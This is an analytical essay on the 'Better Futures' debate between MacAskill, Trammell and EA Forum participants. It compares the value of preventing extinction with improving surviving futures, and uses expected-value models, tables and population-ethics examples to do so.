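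MacAskill has similar doubts. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he imagined a wonderful society that never leaves the solar system and lasts five billion years. About 10²² stars may be within our reach. If value is proportional to the resources people put to good use, that society achieves less than one part in 10²² of what is possible, a conclusion he found very hard to believe.

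The easiest way to avoid this conclusion is to say that value has a ceiling, and that a good society in one solar system could come close to it. *No Easy Eutopia* argues that most plausible views make a near-best future hard to reach, including views that put the ceiling on the value of the whole universe. The universe is so large that humanity's contribution would still be roughly proportional to the resources it used. This argument doesn't affect someone who puts a low ceiling on the value of human civilisation itself. If she sets S at 0.8 and F at 0.9, raising S to 1 adds 0.18, while raising F to 1 adds only 0.08.

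### Neglectedness and tractability

The ratios in the model show how much there is to gain, but not how much anyone can achieve. With S at 0.8 and F at 0.1, a project that halved the risk of catastrophe would add 0.01, while one that raised F by a tenth of a percentage point would add 0.0008. MacAskill and Trammell therefore compare the two problems on scale, neglectedness (how little work others are doing) and tractability (how much progress extra work would bring).

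Most people don't want to die, so they have a reason to support work on survival even if they never think about the distant future. The American government values preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, MacAskill and Trammell calculate that Americans would pay more than $1 trillion for a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point in the chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. Tremlett doubted that the figure officials use for small risks could be extended that far. Even so, it is hard to imagine comparable public demand for using other galaxies wisely.

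The same difference makes Flourishing harder to work on. A company or a single country can stockpile protective equipment or pay for research on AI safety. Rights for digital minds or rules for settling space would probably need new laws, perhaps international ones, and people who profit from digital workers might oppose them. Work that starts now might also come too late, since the study of AI safety took many years to develop. MacAskill and Trammell say work on Flourishing looks comparatively better if AI that matches human abilities is at least three years away.

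They reply that problems seldom differ in tractability by more than about a hundredfold. Suppose that doubling the resources spent on an ordinary problem solves 10% of it. If a problem were ten times less tractable, each doubling would solve 1%, so solving 10% would take ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources. If a problem were ten times more tractable, one doubling would almost solve it, and there can't be many large, neglected problems that easy. They admit that some problems are hopeless, usually because nobody can think of a way to begin.

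Their more persuasive reply is that preventing an AI takeover also looked hopeless a decade earlier, when there was almost nowhere to work or donate and MacAskill and Trammell were sceptical themselves. Research and new organisations changed that. They think work on Flourishing could develop in the same way, starting with small versions of the problems, such as who may mine asteroids or what values to give present AI systems. This is encouraging, but they chose a field that grew, and other fields may have looked just as hopeless and remained so.

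Their final, rough guesses are that Flourishing has about 100 times the scale of Surviving, is 10 to 100 times more neglected, and is 10 to 100 times less tractable. Multiplying these guesses would make work on Flourishing 10 to 1,000 times more valuable than work on Surviving. Yet they conclude only that it is at least "in the same ballpark", and MacAskill says he isn't confident that it matters more because he is unsure how tractable it is. The cautious conclusion is easier to defend than the multiplied figure, because an error in any one of the guesses could change the result by a factor of ten.

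At the symposium, the AI researcher and grantmaker Tyler John argued that Flourishing could matter more even if extinction were very likely. He supposed a 90% chance of doom and a best future 1,000 times as good as the one we should expect if we survive. In the model, S is then 0.1 and F is 0.001. Raising S to 1 adds 0.0009, while raising F to 1 adds 0.0999, about 111 times as much. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, replied that nobody has shown that people can control an AI much cleverer than they are, and that no good future is possible without such control. If he is right, nobody can raise F until someone solves the control problem, so the larger gain is irrelevant for now.

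David Manheim, another commenter, asked whether the case for better futures depends on setting aside the worlds in which AI safety is hopeless. John said his case did not, as he was comparing expected values across all possibilities. But he added that in practice he spent more on reducing extinction risk, partly because he would prefer not to die in his thirties.

### If a future without humans is not worth zero

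MacAskill and Trammell's S is the chance of avoiding a future locked into a value within a tenth of a percentage point of zero. If a pandemic killed every human but another species later built a civilisation that made a significant difference to the universe, they would count that as survival. They measure value by the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the universe, so wild animals that would suffer with or without us don't affect the total.

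The model can be extended to compare human survival with each of the four futures without humans, although MacAskill and Trammell do not extend it in this way. Let S now be the probability that humanity, including its descendants, survives the century, and let F be the value of the future if it does. Let E be the expected value of the future if humanity does not survive. Zero now means a universe in which nothing good or bad happens. Then:

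EV = S·F + (1 − S)·E

A small increase in S shifts probability from E to F, so each unit of S is worth F − E. With F at 0.1, the value of work on survival changes as follows.

| E | F − E | Value of work on survival, compared with E = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.15 | Half as much again |
| 0 | 0.10 | The same |
| +0.05 | 0.05 | Half as much |
| +0.10 | 0 | None |

If E were above 0.1, human survival would make the future worse on average. Shiller believes roughly this about a future with well-designed artificial successors. Whether E is positive or negative depends on what comes after humans.

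| What follows humanity | E is negative if | E is positive if |
|---|---|---|
| A lifeless world | Never | Unseen beauty has value in itself |
| A world of animals | Their suffering outweighs their enjoyment | Their enjoyment outweighs their suffering |
| A machine civilisation | It runs many minds that suffer | Its minds have good lives |
| A new intelligent species | It spreads more suffering than happiness | It does roughly what a decent humanity would have done |

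The animals could move E by as much as 0.05 in either direction only if value has a low upper limit, so that what happens on one planet is a significant share of everything that could matter. If value is instead proportional to resources, the animals on one planet count for almost nothing beside 10²² stars, even over hundreds of millions of years, and E for a world of animals is practically zero. A machine civilisation or a new species could change E greatly on either theory of value, because it could spread through space.

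A small chance of a very bad future could be enough to make E −0.05. In a draft, MacAskill estimates that bads should count for more than comparable goods, with suffering getting about 4 to 10 times as much weight as happiness. A machine civilisation that filled the universe with suffering as thoroughly as a best feasible future would fill it with happiness might then have a value of −5. If the chance of that were 1% and the other possibilities averaged zero, E would be −0.05.

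Even with the extension, raising F adds more value than raising S in the original example. With E at −0.05, raising S from 0.8 to 1 adds 0.03, while raising F to 1 still adds 0.72. The two gains would be equal only if E were −3.5. But the extension does change the ranking of different ways to protect humanity. If an engineered virus would leave a future worth +0.05, because a good successor species might evolve, and an AI takeover would leave one worth −0.05, then preventing a percentage point of takeover risk is worth three times as much as preventing a point of pandemic risk.

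MacAskill makes a related argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He thinks it more likely than not that another species would build a civilisation if humans died out and most other mammals did not. He also thinks there is around a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe if no life from Earth did. If both chances are 50%, there is only a 25% chance that nobody replaces us. If the replacements would do as well as we would, E is 0.075 and F − E is 0.025, so preventing extinction is worth 75% less than it first seemed, a reduction MacAskill also gives as an example.

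His estimate for a new species is optimistic, since intelligence like ours appeared only once in the 400 million years when the air could support it. At the symposium, Mogensen thought it quite plausible that no other lineage would develop a technological culture. If the chance of a new species is 10% instead of 50%, the chance that nobody replaces us is 45%, and the reduction is 55%.

In the extended formula, a third way to improve the future is to raise E. Each unit of E is worth 1 − S, or 0.2 in the example, compared with 0.8 for each unit of F. *Better Futures* recommends that some people try to improve what would happen after humans lost control, for instance by giving AI systems values that would lead to a fairly good future without us. Very few people want to spend their lives preparing for a world in which their side has lost, so this work will probably stay neglected.

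### Whether improvements would last

A common objection to work on Flourishing is that its effects will fade over time. Extinction is permanent, but a good law might not survive the next government, let alone the next million years. Mogensen raised this worry with MacAskill at the symposium and asked whether the case for better futures depends on values becoming locked in soon.

MacAskill gave a longer answer in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, published a few months after the symposium. He argues that people who want to prevent an AI takeover already rely on the kind of judgement they distrust. A takeover would probably leave a growing civilisation of machines. To think this outcome is bad in the long run, we have to judge that the machines' civilisation would be worse than ours. If we can judge that, MacAskill sees no strong reason why we couldn't also judge whether American or Chinese domination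 of the world would be better.

He also argues that history has been changeable for reasons that may soon disappear. It could still settle into one lasting outcome, just as a roulette ball ends up in one slot after an unpredictable spin. Besides guarding an institution's values, advanced AI could let rulers live indefinitely and design a population that never wanted to rebel. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first could keep them for as long as they liked.

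A world government could keep power indefinitely without planning that far ahead. It might first secure its power for ten years, then use that time to secure another twenty, then forty, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He expects events this century to settle about a third of the present uncertainty about how good the future will be, and thinks events other than extinction or AI takeover will settle most of that third.

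These arguments make it plausible that some choices this century will have very long effects, but they are less convincing about whether well-meaning people can predict those effects. MacAskill suggests that America's founders may turn out to have shaped the far future, if the United States is first to build superintelligent AI and then uses AI to enforce liberal institutions forever. The founders would have liked that result, but it would depend on machines they could not have imagined. Someone who campaigns today for rules about distant galaxies might be just as lucky, or might entrench a mistake.

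Mogensen said his gut reaction was that extinction this century is at least as likely as lock-in, though he had not thought about it much. MacAskill thinks lock-in is quite a bit more likely than extinction. He also thinks much of today's work would matter indirectly. For example, a law about digital minds might not last, but it could influence the people who later make a lasting decision.

### The debate of March 2025

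The symposium was part of a week-long debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, which the organisers described in *Announcing: Existential Choices Debate Week*. Users placed themselves on a line to show whether they thought the next talented person or donor would do more good by reducing the chance of "our extinction" or by "increasing the value of futures where we survive". In a footnote, the organisers defined "our" as "earth-originating intelligent life", because most of the future's value is probably in worlds with flourishing digital minds.

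The question was therefore about total extinction, so most of the danger from AI fell under making the future better rather than survival. The organisers also put permanent dictatorships and futures full of suffering in that category.

Some participants thought the remaining extinction scenarios were very unlikely. Moorhouse put the chance of such an extinction this century at much less than 1%, because he found it hard to imagine an AI catastrophe that left no AI behind. MacAskill put the chance of passing a point of no return at 1% to 5%. This could happen, for example, if a disaster killed humans and most other mammals and no technological species ever evolved again. Colbourn's estimate was about 90%, because he expected AI to destroy all other life and didn't think the surviving machines would be alive or matter morally.

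These numbers differ so much partly because the participants were estimating different things. The organisers tried to clarify that a world of conscious machines with good lives did not count as extinction, while a world of machines that felt nothing did. Voters then had to decide whether the machines would be conscious. MacAskill thought there was at least an 80% chance that an AI takeover would produce many conscious AIs. Manheim was surprised, since machines without consciousness might be simpler and more useful.

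In the *Discussion Thread* for the debate, one user ignored the footnote and voted for preventing extinction because of the danger from AI. Another, Owen, took the footnote literally and voted the other way, although he also thought AI risk deserved the most attention. Both users wanted more people to work on much the same problem.

MacAskill proposed replacing the two options with four: ensuring that intelligent life from Earth has some future, making human-controlled futures better, making AI-controlled futures better, and making human-controlled futures more likely. This fits well with the extended model, in which preventing an AI takeover is worth F minus the value of the machines' future, whether or not anyone calls that future extinction.

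One commenter on the announcement ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst. Enlightened human control came first, followed by a society about as democratic as today's and then a human dictatorship. Next came the extinction of humans but not other primates, who might produce a new civilisation, and then the complete destruction of life on Earth, which the debate's definition counted as extinction. A takeover by AI with bad goals ranked lower still, because the machines might fill space that aliens with better values would otherwise have used.

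Discussion on the forum resumed in April 2026, when Toby's *Better Futures Highlight Week* invited critiques of the whole series and questions for Moorhouse, and MacAskill (2026) reposted the full text of the 2025 argument in *The Basic Case for Better Futures*. A favourable essay, *the case for trying to make good futures better*, reports that the series dramatically changed its writer's mind about the best thing to do. The writer now works for Forethought, so this is weak evidence of what outsiders think of the argument.

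### Whether surviving is good at all

MacAskill and Trammell assume that F is positive. If F were negative and extinction were worth zero, every increase in S would do harm. In the discussion thread, several voters thought F could be negative, since future people might treat digital minds as people now treat farm animals. One thought the average future was bad on our present course, and another said the most honest answer was that they had no idea.

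Such doubts are reasonable, since a person who can't tell whether factory farming will still exist in a century can hardly be confident about what will happen around distant stars. But the doubts also make extinction hard to welcome, because someone who doesn't know the sign of F can't assume it is negative. They give her a reason to prefer work that would improve the future whether F is positive or negative, such as preventing the abuse of digital minds.

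That work also needs some judgement about what is good. Another voter pointed out that plans for the future that would have seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably look bad to him now, so he preferred to ensure there was a future and let others shape it. MacAskill's answer is to aim for what he calls viatopia, a society that can guide itself towards a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. Such a society would face little risk of catastrophe, include many moral views and avoid making irreversible decisions in haste. Aiming for viatopia doesn't commit anyone to a particular utopia, although a voter who distrusts all long-term plans could also distrust this one.

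Michael St Jules, an independent researcher at the symposium, favoured Flourishing for a different reason. He thinks we should make people's lives go well but have no reason to create people just because they would be happy. On this view, preventing extinction mainly benefits the billions now alive, while the number of beings who will need good treatment if we survive could be astronomically larger.

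Mogensen replied with four imaginary outcomes. The numbers are each person's wellbeing, and a dash means that the person never exists.

| Outcome | Ann | Bob | Carl | Dina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −2 | – | – |
| B | 5 | – | 2 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 2 | – |
| D | 5 | −2 | 6 | – |

If adding a happy person never makes things better, D is no better than A, because it only adds Carl. B and C seem equally good, since each contains three people with wellbeing of 5, 2 and 2. C and D contain the same people and have the same total wellbeing, 9, so a utilitarian should rank them equally. (Mogensen thought D had the higher total, but the argument also works with a tie.) B is then as good as D, and so no better than A. Yet B prevents Bob's miserable life and creates two good lives instead, so it is surely better than A.

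St Jules found the example compelling, but he took it as a reason to doubt that outcomes can be ranked as better or worse overall. He would rather ask what is good or bad from each individual's point of view. This view is consistent, but it gives up the single scale of value that the model requires. Someone who keeps the scale will find it hard to avoid counting happy future lives as a benefit of survival.

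### What people would do differently

One participant at the symposium asked how settling the debate would change anyone's work. Another had trouble finding good examples of such changes. Someone who cared mainly about Flourishing would give less weight to asteroids and supervolcanoes and more to the rights of digital minds. Someone who cared mainly about extinction might concentrate on keeping AI systems under control.

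Much of the most promising work would help with both, so pursuing it doesn't require knowing the ratio of S to F. A commenter on the announcement compared this to avoiding a serious car crash, which could kill you or leave you badly injured. Likewise, making governments and companies more careful with advanced AI could reduce both the chance that it kills everyone and the chance that a few people use it to rule the rest.

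Pandemics are harder to classify, because a disease that killed a large part of humanity, but not all, might destroy democratic governments or might frighten the survivors into cooperating. The participant who raised this guessed that the two effects roughly cancel out. If so, most of the long-term value of preventing pandemics comes from the small chance that one would kill everyone, and that value depends on what would happen on an Earth left to the other animals.
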